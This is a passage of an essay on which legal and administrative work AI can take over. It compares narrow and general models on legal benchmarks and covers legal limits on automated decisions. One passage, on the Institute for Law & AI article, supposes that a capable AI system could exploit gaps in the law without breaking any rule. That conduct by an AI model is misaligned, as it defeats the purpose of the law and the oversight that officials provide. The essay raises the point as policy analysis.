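Dai and Shah also argued about this. Shah expected AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people, and so to speed up philosophy and technology about equally. Shah thought AI might even narrow the gap between the two, because humans are barely capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement, but called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. Dai thought developers might neglect philosophical ability because the market pays more for technical ability. Dai allowed that AI might acquire it for the same mysterious reasons that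 humans did, but thought it risky to rely on this, and Shah agreed that this was a strong argument for Dai's side. Shah also admitted having no good arguments for optimism, and had removed the optimism from a draft newsletter for that reason.

Even if all four premises are true, governments could in principle hold back a dangerous technology until they had good advice about it. Dai counts a long pause in technological progress among the ways things could go well, but thinks coordinating one would be difficult. The argument also has little bearing on most court and agency work. A benefits office could automate nearly all its claims processing even if the government had no AI system to advise it on new technologies.

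### Which legal work people can check

Dai's point about missing checks also applies to ordinary legal practice. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) divide legal uses of AI into processing information, predicting the future, and work that involves creativity, reasoning or judgement. For each task, they ask whether it has a clear correct answer and whether the system has access to the relevant information.

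Information-processing tasks usually have a clear right answer, and the information needed to reach it is usually available. Developers can test a program that sorts requests for legal help by area of law, for example, by comparing its labels with lawyers' labels. The right answer is sometimes disputed, as in a 2023 lawsuit in which Kaiser Aluminum Warrick and US Magnesium fought over how much text one of them could black out. Preparing a legal filing has no single right answer, because reasonable lawyers choose different strategies. Predictions of court rulings or reoffending suffer mainly from missing information, such as a defendant's intentions.

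Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the tasks whose automation would change the profession most are also the hardest to evaluate, and so the most prone to exaggerated claims. Their conclusion is about evidence, since a task can be hard to evaluate and still be easy for a machine. A model might write excellent briefs without anybody being able to prove it. Models have improved greatly since the paper appeared in February 2024, but there is still no set of correct answers for grading a legal filing.

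The paper also gives an example of a difficult job that contains an easy one. Deciding a disability claim takes judgement, but the US Social Security Administration uses a simple model to spot faults in its decisions, such as a refusal that does not address one of the claimant's medical complaints. The model needs only the claim and the text of the decision to find this fault, and a person can quickly confirm it.

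### Five marks of a task that needs general reasoning

These arguments suggest five signs that a task needs general reasoning. First, the facts that might matter have no fixed limit, as in Riggs v. Palmer. Second, the rule depends on open-textured terms such as "vehicle". Third, values conflict and lawmakers have not ranked them, as when a child's toy car disturbs the quiet of a park. Fourth, no past case is close enough to follow. Fifth, nobody can check the answer independently, whereas an engineer can check one by running an experiment.

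A task can show each mark to a greater or lesser degree, and one mark alone does not settle whether the task needs general reasoning. "Relevant" is an open-textured word, for example, yet software ranks documents by relevance well enough to be useful. A missing check leaves developers without the feedback they would need to train a narrow system and the evidence they would need to trust it, but unlike the other marks, it does not make the task itself harder.

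A parking fine and an asylum claim are both official decisions about one person, but they differ on every mark:

| Mark | Parking fine | Asylum claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbounded relevant facts | Place, time, signs and permit usually settle it | Almost anything about the applicant's life or home country may matter |
| Open-textured terms | A few, such as "loading" | Central ones, such as "persecution" and "well-founded fear" |
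| Conflicting values | Seldom, outside emergencies | Doubtful cases pit the danger of a wrong refusal against that of a wrong grant |
| No close precedent | Thousands of nearly identical cases exist | A coup last month can make older cases a poor guide |
| No independent check | A photograph can show the car and the sign | Nobody may ever learn what would have happened to the applicant |

Even a parking fine can be a hard case. A driver may have stopped on a yellow line because a passenger was having a heart attack, and a camera will not record the reason. The driver has a motive to appeal, so the software does not have to recognise the hard case by itself. This safeguard fails for drivers who don't know they can appeal, or who pay because it is less trouble.

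People can easily overestimate how far success with parking fines carries over to other legal work. The American company DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" to help people contest parking tickets, among other things. In January 2023, as Kapoor and colleagues recount, its chief executive offered a million dollars to any lawyer who would argue a case before the US Supreme Court by repeating the software's words from an earpiece. He soon backed down. The Court bans electronic devices in the courtroom, but even if it allowed them, the attempt would have shown little about parking tickets, because the Court mostly hears disputes that lower courts have found hard to settle.

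Narrow systems suit some parts of an asylum claim. Software can check whether the applicant met the deadline and find recent reports on the country. Kapoor and colleagues warn that officials may reject a claim because machine translation got the context wrong, even though translation looks like another task for narrow systems and they class it as information processing. If the software turns "we" into "I" in a written statement, for example, the applicant may seem to contradict the statement at the interview. The official then has to work out whether the applicant lied, forgot or was mistranslated.

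## The case that general models get there first

A third position is that general-purpose models, rather than collections of narrow systems, will take over most legal work. Developers trained models on text about almost every subject before anyone had built enough separate services to run a law office, and companies that sell legal AI now start from those models. Harvey is one such company, although its co-founder expects specialised superintelligence to come before the general kind. Its paper *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports tests of models from outside AI developers and lists the choice of model as one design decision, alongside the harness and any further training.

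People who hold this position can agree with Dai that much of the work needs general reasoning. They would add only that automating it therefore had to wait for general-purpose models, which now exist.

### One foundation for many tasks

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued against Drexler's account in 2023. He understood it to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computing power as the task allows. Automation would then spread slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. Barnett thought this made sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny, but not once a good model took roughly 10^25 calculations to train. It is much cheaper to train one foundation model on broad data and then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task.

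Barnett illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. Now suppose instead that general ability costs $999 billion, once, and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Almost every task would become affordable to automate at about the same time, so they would be automated together. In law, a service that reads leases and one that summarises medical evidence would share nearly all of their costs, so it might be worth building a service even for an obscure tribunal.

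The weak point in this argument is the assumption that adapting a general model is cheap. Fine-tuning may be inexpensive, but an agency must also obtain suitable records, test the system and check its output, and the model's ability to do unrelated tasks doesn't make these steps much cheaper.

Barnett's readers disagreed about how much of Drexler's model still held. One pointed out that Drexler had never said specialised systems would know little, and had argued that broad knowledge could help a system do a bounded task safely. Barnett replied that his criticism concerned the cost of training, not the breadth of knowledge. Another reader saw a bigger problem. Drexler had described a modular world in which people combine services like products, but in 2023 three large companies each had one large model, and all copies of GPT-4 shared the same memories and much the same values. Barnett agreed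 that this counted against Drexler, but said GPT-4 was still a bounded service because it did not pursue long-term goals together with its copies. The reader attributed this to business strategy and expected models to become agents.

An agent built on a general-purpose model can still be a service in Drexler's sense if its task is bounded. A legal research agent with one question to answer and three hours to do it is a service, however much its model knows. Drexler's account of how to organise AI therefore holds up better than the picture of separately built systems that Barnett and others took from it. But that picture matters more for the 2019 question, because services built on general-purpose models are weak evidence about narrow systems.

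Barnett also expected most important systems to be built on a few base models, and so to have the same faults as those models. An appeals officer who checks a benefit decision with a second product may learn little if both products run on the same model.

### What legal training and legal search add

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a wide range of documents. Learning some medicine helps it predict a surgeon's letter, and learning some building costs helps it predict a builder's invoice. This should help with legal work because lawsuits can involve almost any subject. A claim over a collapsed balcony may depend on carpentry, a spinal injury and an insurance policy, and a system trained only on judgments would learn only as much carpentry as earlier courts had written down.

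Further legal training can then improve a general model's legal work a good deal. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team mostly from Tsinghua University turned Qwen3, a general-purpose model, into a family of Chinese legal models. The largest has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, while some general-purpose models have a trillion. The team first continued the pretraining on about 100 billion text fragments, 60% legal and 40% general, including the general text to preserve what the model had already learned. It then fine-tuned the model on 500,000 examples, including court cases that a larger model had worked through in steps, from finding the facts to applying the rule. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on five kinds of task, from reciting statutes to drafting legal documents.

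The standard version of Qwen3-8B scored 44.6% on JEC-QA, a set of questions from China's legal qualification exam. With the worked examples alone, the legal version scored 52.6%. Adding the extra pretraining raised its score to 56.4%, and adding the reinforcement learning raised it to 62.4%, slightly above GPT-5's 59.4%. The legal training clearly helped, but LegalOne is a poor example of a system built from legal data alone, because general-purpose models supplied the starting point, worked through the cases and graded the results.

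The reinforcement learning used only legal tasks, yet it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 65.6% to 73.2%. This fits Ngo's suspicion that different jobs require many of the same abilities.

Legal search gives a model current law that it can read and cite. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, tested 13 general-purpose models on 413 research questions written by practising US attorneys. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 42.9% of them fully correctly with web and case-law search, but only 8.7% with no tools and a single attempt. This comparison exaggerates the effect of search a little, because the model also lost the chance to work in several steps, but the scores of all 13 models fell sharply.

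Search doesn't always help models answer legal questions. Vaddi (2026) tested nine small or inexpensive models in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* Adding retrieved passages raised their average accuracy on questions about contract clauses from 57% to about 62%, but lowered it from 54% to about 45% on a test of identifying what an earlier case had decided. Two quite different search methods gave nearly the same results, so Vaddi suspects the models made poor use of the passages.

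### Small legal models against large general ones

Several Chinese teams have given legal and general-purpose models the same tasks. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,462 real judgments. Each model receives the text up to and including the court's findings of fact, then writes the reasoning and the ruling. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the model's output matches the court's decision on points such as the statutes cited, the length of a criminal sentence or the sum owed. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 649 open-ended questions, some adapted from real requests for advice and others written in exam style. Experts broke these down into 12,337 marking criteria. LegalOne's developers used JEC-QA and LexEval, a broad collection of legal tasks.

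| Test | LegalOne-8B | Best general-purpose model | Best other legal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChJGBench, criminal cases | 0.776 | 0.801 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.367 (WisdomInterrogatory) |
| ChJGBench, civil cases | 0.657 | 0.730 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.395 (WisdomInterrogatory) |
| ChJGBench, administrative cases | 0.572 | 0.677 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.334 (WisdomInterrogatory) |
| LexRubric, all questions | 65.1% | 75.2% (Kimi K2.6) | 17.9% (Farui-Plus) |
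| LexRubric, hardest 117 questions | 36.7% | 51.3% (Qwen3.6-Max-Preview) | 5.5% (Farui-Plus) |
| JEC-QA | 62.4% | 65.3% (Kimi K2) | None tested |
| LexEval | 71.2% | 72.8% (Kimi K2) | None tested |

LegalOne comes close to the best general-purpose models on exam questions and criminal cases but falls behind on civil and administrative cases. Hu and colleagues suggest that criminal judgments may be more alike in structure and reasoning. One of the widest gaps is in predicting what a court will order a public body to do, such as annul a decision or make it again. LegalOne scored 0.574 on this task, and Grok-4 scored 0.796.

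The pattern is similar on the hardest questions. LegalOne ranked eighth of 18 models on LexRubric overall, ahead of GPT-5.2, but twelfth, behind GPT-5.2, on the questions where no model reached 75%. Legal training seems to help most when new cases resemble earlier ones, as the argument from general reasoning would predict. However, LegalOne is far smaller than its rivals, so these tests cannot separate the effects of size and specialisation.

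Chen and colleagues attribute the other legal models' low scores largely to their earlier release. They add that the two Saul models, which scored lowest, come from outside the Chinese legal system. Size does not explain the low scores, since LawLLM-7B is nearly as large as LegalOne-8B and also specialises in Chinese law, but it scored 10.9% on LexRubric against LegalOne's 65.1%.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a companion to ChJGBench, comes closer to isolating the effect of the underlying model. The team gave two general-purpose models of the same size the same legal training. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, rose from 0.337 to 0.645 on ChJGBench, and Qwen3-8B, from 2025, rose from 0.641 to 0.779. The training brought the older model roughly to where the newer one had started and narrowed the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.13. Age probably does not explain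 the whole difference, since Qwen3's Chinese developers are likely to have trained it on more Chinese text.

The trained Qwen3 also beat every general-purpose model in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.747. This is the best result here for specialised models. However, the team had trained it on millions of examples from Chinese court documents, and the test was to write parts of such documents. The same team designed both the training and the test, and compared it only with models from 2025 or earlier, not the Gemini 4 or GPT-6 generation. Its results were mixed on tests less like its training data. It came first on a US test of reasoning about causation, but scored 68.8% on questions about judicial ethics in New York, where GPT-5.1 scored 83.6%.

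A small legal model can therefore match or beat a much larger general one on the work it was trained for, if it starts from a recent general model. Its developers must repeat the training whenever a better general model appears, or it will fall behind as LawLLM did.

### Whole pieces of lawyers' work

Most of these tests provide established facts and a framed question. The best general-purpose models now do well on such short tasks, with accuracy of about 88% in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which runs a long-established set of legal reasoning problems. Results are much more mixed on the longer pieces of work that lawyers are paid to do.

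OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. The research group Epoch AI explains that experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The tasks include legal briefs, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, which reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly all sectors. A result for a whole sector is weak evidence of how well a model writes briefs, however, and the models of 2026 are much stronger than Claude Opus 4.1.

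Vals AI's *VLAIR* report of October 2025 gives more direct evidence on whether legal products add much to a general-purpose model. It compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without generative AI, on 200 questions about US law. The lawyers averaged 71% for accuracy, ChatGPT 80% and the legal products between 79% and 81%, according to figures republished by Xira. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* says the legal products beat ChatGPT, "but only just", when the quality of sources and presentation also counted. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) reports that lawyers still did better on questions that needed deeper nuance.

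These products may not have been the best on sale. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that key companies stayed away and that at least one major vendor took part but would not let Vals AI publish its results. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores make legal products as a group look better than they are. But the scores may understate what such products can do if the market leaders stayed away because they had nothing to gain from taking part.

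*Legal Research Bench*, from the same company a year later, has much stricter grading. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion the attorneys considered necessary and its citations pass verification. The best model scored the 42.9% mentioned above, although it earned 85.4% of the available partial credit. The average pass rate across the 13 models was 44.2% in health law but 14.9% in family law. Questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities had a pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% for the rest. The attorneys wrote only questions with objective answers, so the test leaves out strategy, negotiation and advising a client.

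Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gives an agent a client's files and requires finished documents or spreadsheets that a senior lawyer could review. The full set has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas, with about 75,000 marking criteria (Baruo, 2026, *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*). In May 2026 the leading models fully completed fewer than 10% of the tasks. In July the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version, in which Claude Fable 5 came first with 14.2% and 13 of 28 models completed no tasks. In November Gemini 4 Argon completed 27.1% of 120 unpublished tasks in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). The versions differ too much for these figures to be read as a trend.

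Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in the November test but failed nearly three quarters of the tasks. The public figures imply about 60 criteria per task. If the unpublished tasks are similar, drafts average about two faults each, and a model whose faults were spread at random would complete only about 10% of the tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed just over a quarter, so its faults must bunch together in some drafts and leave others clean. A lawyer doesn't know in advance which kind of draft they have. Correcting two faults in a long agreement may take ten minutes, but finding them can mean reading the whole agreement against the client's files, so review time may fall much less than the score suggests.

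The November ranking also counts against the simple version of this position, that the most capable general model is always the best at legal work. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.3% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5.0%, although both are among the strongest general-purpose models. An earlier Claude model led the July version of the test, so some of the difference may come from how well a model works with the test's software and file formats.

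### From invented cases to missing ones

The best-known failing of earlier systems was citing made-up legal authorities. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research products and found that these hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Drozdov and colleagues cite this result as a reason to check every source. General-purpose models did much worse, and Vaddi quotes rates of 58% to 88% from research of that period. At the time, this gap was a strong argument for buying a legal product.

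General-purpose models can now use legal search themselves, and their mistakes have changed. In *Legal Research Bench*, only 4.3% of answers, or about one in 17 of those that failed, met every criterion of substance but had a link that was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. This figure isn't directly comparable with Stanford's, because the questions and systems were different, a hallucination can be a false statement of law as well as an invented case, and some answers with bad citations will have failed on other grounds too. Still, most failing answers now omit or get wrong something the attorneys considered essential, such as a controlling statute, and 29.5% of all answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points.

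A missing statute is harder to catch than an invented case because checking the citations won't reveal it, as with the brief that neglected arbitration. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know the law already or repeat some of the research. Invented cases still reach the courts despite better tools, because lawyers can still use a model without search or file its draft without reading it.

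### Where small models keep an advantage

Defenders of small specialised models reply that most organisations don't need a model that can do everything. Vaddi gives three reasons to avoid the largest models: cost, delay and the privacy of legal documents. A law firm can keep its clients' files private by running a small model on its own computers. Across Vaddi's three tests, a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time averaged 46.5%, against 47.2% for GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost commercial model from 2024. But the small model was also general-purpose, so the result supports small models rather than specialised ones.

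*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI in 28 academic disciplines and reports that small specialised models often outperform much larger general ones. It suggests two reasons: a specialised model uses none of its capacity for casual conversation, and developers can train it against established facts, such as those in a chemical database. The second reason applies to calculating a benefit or sorting letters by subject, but hardly to deciding a custody dispute.

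The cost argument for narrow systems has weakened as general-purpose models have become cheaper. In the November run of Harvey's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 per task, while Muse Ember completed 25.0% of the tasks for 12 cents each. Both amounts are tiny compared with a lawyer's fee. Cost and predictability matter more to an agency that handles millions of letters. Such an agency can test a small model on 10,000 old letters, measure its error rate and then leave it unchanged for years, whereas the provider of a large model may change or withdraw it.

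Barnett also expected specialised models to remain in use, because general ones cost more to run. Developers would fine-tune a general model for a task and then compress it as much as the task allowed. A model for translation might be compressed a lot, but one that did a chief executive's work hardly at all. On this view, many of the systems in courts and agencies may end up narrow, but they will be compressed versions of general models that could already do the job.

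## The case that authority is the limit, whatever machines can do

A burglar's sentence is binding because the person who passes it holds the office of judge. A retired judge in the public gallery may know the right sentence better, but has no authority to impose it. Some legal scholars apply similar reasoning to machines, holding that certain decisions are valid only if an accountable person makes them, so better AI, whether narrow or general, cannot automate them.

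The argument from authority, unlike Dai's, would still hold if machines learned to reason generally. But it covers less of the work, because it applies only to the decision itself. A court could accept it completely and still let software find the precedents, summarise the evidence and draft the order. How much human work it protects depends on how much the judge has to do before signing.

### Four reasons for requiring a person

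One reason is that people have a right to a human judge. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, quotes the constitution of the state of Bremen, which has included the line "Man outranks technology and machines" since 1947. Someone who may lose their home can reasonably want to be heard by a person who could imagine being in their place. Even a machine that made fewer mistakes than judges would not give them that. But this is a better reason for letting people insist on a human judge than for forcing one on them. A builder who has waited two years for a hearing about an unpaid invoice might gladly accept a program that could decide the case within a week.

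Courts also owe the losing side reasons. In a paper covered by Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification specific to the case and can defend it. A statistical system cannot supply one, however accurate it is. If a program's only justification is that 80% of tenants with similar records lost, the tenant has no reasoning about their own case to contest.

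Language models weaken part of this argument, because they can write reasons about this tenant's lease, and the tenant can challenge those reasons on appeal. De Oliveira would still object that no human wrote them. However, clerks already draft many judgments, and judges make the reasons their own by reading, correcting and signing them. If that is enough for a clerk's draft, it is hard to see why the duty to give reasons would rule out a machine's draft, provided the judge actually reads it.

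The third reason is democratic authorisation. Mauro Zamboni, a law professor in Stockholm, separates two things that legislatures do, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). They gather, organise, compare and communicate knowledge, which he calls their epistemic function. They also exercise legislative judgement, which means choosing the future direction of the law, balancing competing public interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. Zamboni thinks AI can greatly strengthen the epistemic function, but legislative judgement should stay with institutions that have democratic authority to legislate.

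For a proposed tax on sugary drinks, a system could estimate how far sales would fall and who would pay most. The legislature would have to decide whether to accept a heavier burden on poor households in return for fewer cases of diabetes. In practice, estimating and deciding overlap. If the system compares three tax rates but leaves out a subsidy for fruit, it has narrowed the legislature's choice before the vote.

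Zamboni also argues that legislation creates a future, while AI's knowledge depends on the past. This claim is about what AI can do and may become less true. The claim about authorisation would hold even if AI could forecast perfectly, because voters can remove a legislator who chose the tax but cannot remove a model.

The last reason is that human officials can refuse to carry out unlawful orders. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that soldiers and civil servants restrain a government in this way. They may refuse because they fear prosecution, care about their reputation or have a crisis of conscience. An obedient AI system would have none of these motives, and one system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. Developers could design systems to refuse unlawful orders, an idea the article's author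 has supported elsewhere, but a capable system could exploit gaps in the law without breaking any rule.

The article therefore proposes that the US Congress forbid the use of AI by default in areas such as criminal investigation and domestic military operations, and pass a law for each system it is willing to allow. Congress might approve narrow systems in advance as a class, because they seem unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilising. This exemption is sensible for a single program that reads number plates. But if Drexler is right that many narrow services can together do the work of an office, a government could use the exemption to replace the office one service at a time, until no civil servants were left there to refuse its orders.

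### Bound and discretionary decisions in Germany

German law nearly writes the distinction between human and machine authority into statute. It separates bound decisions, whose outcome the law fixes once the facts are known, from discretionary decisions, which leave the official a choice. Since 2017, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if a specific legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". A margin of appreciation is latitude in assessing something like an exam answer, and courts review such assessments only lightly.

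Agencies have made little use of this power. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention only a few practical examples, namely broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration. Software that merely supports officials is much more common and faces few obstacles under German law.

If an authority automates a decision without the necessary legal provision, scholars tend to regard the decision as unlawful but not void, so it stands until somebody challenges it. If the decision also required discretion, they say it may be void, meaning it never had any legal effect. This is the clearest case in which a decision could fail because no person made it.

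Some bound decisions are hard to make, and some discretionary ones are easy. A statute may fix the outcome once there is a "prevailing public interest", but somebody still has to judge whether there is one. An official may also have discretion on paper but only one lawful option in practice. For example, an authority that can choose whether to order repairs to a wall must order them when the wall is about to fall on a playground. Some scholars think a machine may lawfully decide such cases. Bound decisions can also go badly wrong, as they did when Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts.

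The German legislature seems to have chosen bound decisions partly because computers could handle them and courts could fully review them. To that extent, section 35a reflects a limit of capability as well as authority. Legislators can relax it as machines improve, and in places they already have. The tax code allows a fully automated assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, a test that can change with the technology. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 replaces the ban on discretion with regular checks of the algorithms, and requires authorities to offer non-digital advice and hearings.

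German law also provides several ways out of the automated process. A tax return goes to an official if a risk program finds something unusual, if the office selects it for a random check, or if the taxpayer requests this in a special section of the form. Under the general act, an authority must consider significant facts that a person supplies and that the automated procedure would have missed. Even in German courts, a creditor can obtain an automated order to pay without a judge examining the claim, but if the debtor objects in time, the dispute can go to an ordinary court.

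In these procedures, the machine's decision stands unless something brings in a person. This is enough to protect a right to human judgement if people know they have that right, but it doesn't satisfy a requirement that a person make every decision.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies to companies as well as public bodies. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

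The word "solely" seems to let an organisation evade the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a case about Schufa, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. Schufa argued in effect that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if it largely determines whether the bank refuses credit. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a commentator's worry that this could weaken protection in practice, because it is much harder to prove how far a score influenced a person than to establish whether a person took part in the decision.

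The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be written as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and fears that human intervention would become a formality. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text among the member states that appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 therefore still applies.

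Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further, replacing the British version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow automated decisions, subject to safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so the safeguards still apply if a person adds only a token signature.

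Under the British rules, a person may become involved only after the machine has decided, and only if somebody asks. Parliament was entitled to make that change, which weakens the claim that some decisions can never be automated, however capable machines become. Authority comes from law, and legislatures can usually give it to a process in which a machine decides. The claim is stronger where a constitution protects the human role, because an ordinary statute cannot remove that role.

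### Rules for judges

The EU's AI Act does not ban AI from courts, but it treats systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, fall outside this category. Developers of high-risk systems must document them, test their accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027. The Act's preamble states that final decision-making must remain a human activity, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not itself prohibit anything.

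India is considering more explicit rules. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published for comment in June, would confine AI to assisting judges. No court could reach a judgment, or even a finding of fact, by algorithm alone. A judge could not excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming a hallucination or an opaque system. Courts would also have to look for useful applications of AI, such as transcription and translation, and give written reasons for refusing a tool.

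The draft does more than reserve the final decision for people. It would forbid courts to use AI to score the risk that a defendant will flee or reoffend, or to assess whether a witness is credible, even if the judge treated the result only as advice. No authority could relax these bans. Requiring people to decide does not by itself require the bans, since a judge who receives a risk score still decides about bail. The bans make more sense if the drafters doubted that judges would feel free to disagree with the AI's assessment.

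These regulations are not yet law. Each court's chief justice would have to bring them into force, according to The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts*. In late November, the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft. The same report says Kerala's High Court already requires courts across the state to use an AI system to record witness statements.

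### When a judge relies on AI

American courts have begun to deal with judges who may have relied too much on AI. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a Nevada state judge for allegedly using AI alone to issue a ruling. The litigant made almost exactly the argument from authority, claiming that an order made without human thought was not a judicial act, so judges' immunity from lawsuits did not apply.

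In August 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. She held that the act was judicial because issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge and the dispute arose from a case before the defendant judge. Navarro did not decide whether the allegation was true, and immunity applied even if it was. Law professor Eugene Volokh, writing for Reason, points out that such a litigant can still appeal in the state courts or raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings.

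The ruling suggests that, for immunity at least, the judge's office matters more than the judge's thinking. It is weaker evidence about whether the order was valid, because judicial immunity covers even malicious acts, and a judge can be immune from a lawsuit over an order that an appeal court would overturn.

California offers an example of the other route. In March 2026, in *Campos v. Munoz*, an appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports an account of the case by a San Diego judge, who told a conference that the decision put others on notice that they could face discipline for signing AI-generated work unchecked.

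Under the two cases, other courts and disciplinary bodies can hold a judge to account, but a litigant cannot do so by suing for damages. Discipline also depends on somebody noticing the fault. Anyone can discover a false citation by checking it, but there may be no evidence that a judge adopted a well-written draft without thinking about it.

### Where people have agreed to an AI decision-maker

Arbitration is a good test of the position because an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs.

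The parties' consent answers the objection about the right to a human judge, since they can give up that right for themselves. Yet the association kept a human signature, so its system drafts decisions but does not make them. One practical reason may be that the winner may need a court to enforce the award, and a court might not recognise an award that no person made. In domestic arbitration, French law allows only a natural person to be an arbitrator.

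Two building firms could probably agree by contract to be bound by a program's valuation, as they might by a surveyor's. But consent cannot give a program authority over most public decisions. A prosecutor and a defendant cannot settle privately who has the power to imprison, and a benefit claimant with no other income is hardly free to refuse the agency's system. Parents' agreement to accept a program's decision would not bind a court that has to protect their child's interests.

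In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister that would make public procurement free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person who already held office remained legally answerable for it.

Diella therefore shows that a government gave a machine a title, but it is poor evidence that the machine received a minister's authority. A better test would be a lawsuit in which a losing bidder challenged a contract award that no official had approved, because the court would have to decide whether the award was valid.

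### When the signature is a formality

Even if the law requires a person to decide, that person may do very little. Under the 2019 suggestion that people would stay in charge, AI would do most of the thinking and a person would only check that the result made sense, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo replied that the AI would then be like a chief executive and the people like a board of directors. A chief executive's work is nearly all thinking, so a system that can give the right advice can do most of the job. If a court worked this way, the judge would be like the board, able to stop the system but taking no part in its ordinary decisions.

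A quick check like this works when errors are easy to see. It works less well for a draft judgment that omits a relevant statute, and a second AI system may miss the statute too.

People are also inclined to trust the machine. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials who receive an algorithm's recommendation may stop using the discretion the law gives them. Mondaq's *Critical Analysis Of India's Draft Regulations For Use Of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Indian draft for declaring that humans have the final say without adequately addressing this tendency. The draft lets an officer skip verifying an AI output if the officer records reasons.

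Defenders of human authority can reply that a signature has some value even when the signer adds nothing to the decision. The losing party has someone to complain about, the state has someone to discipline, and the signer may be more careful next time. That may be most of what democratic authorisation requires of a minister who answers to voters. But a signature does much less to satisfy the other reasons for requiring a human. A litigant with a right to a human judge presumably wants the judge to consider the case, and an official who approves everything will not notice an unlawful order, let alone refuse it.

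One legal response is to examine what the person actually did, as in the Schufa case and the British rule on meaningful involvement. Another is to withhold the machine's advice, as India's draft would do with risk scores. Both reduce the savings from automation. An officer who approves 400 draft decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the officer can complete only 24 a day, and the agency needs about 17 officers to review all 400. Whether authority limits how much of the work can be automated, or only requires a person to sign off at the end, depends largely on whether an appeal court will accept the 72-second approval or require the full review.

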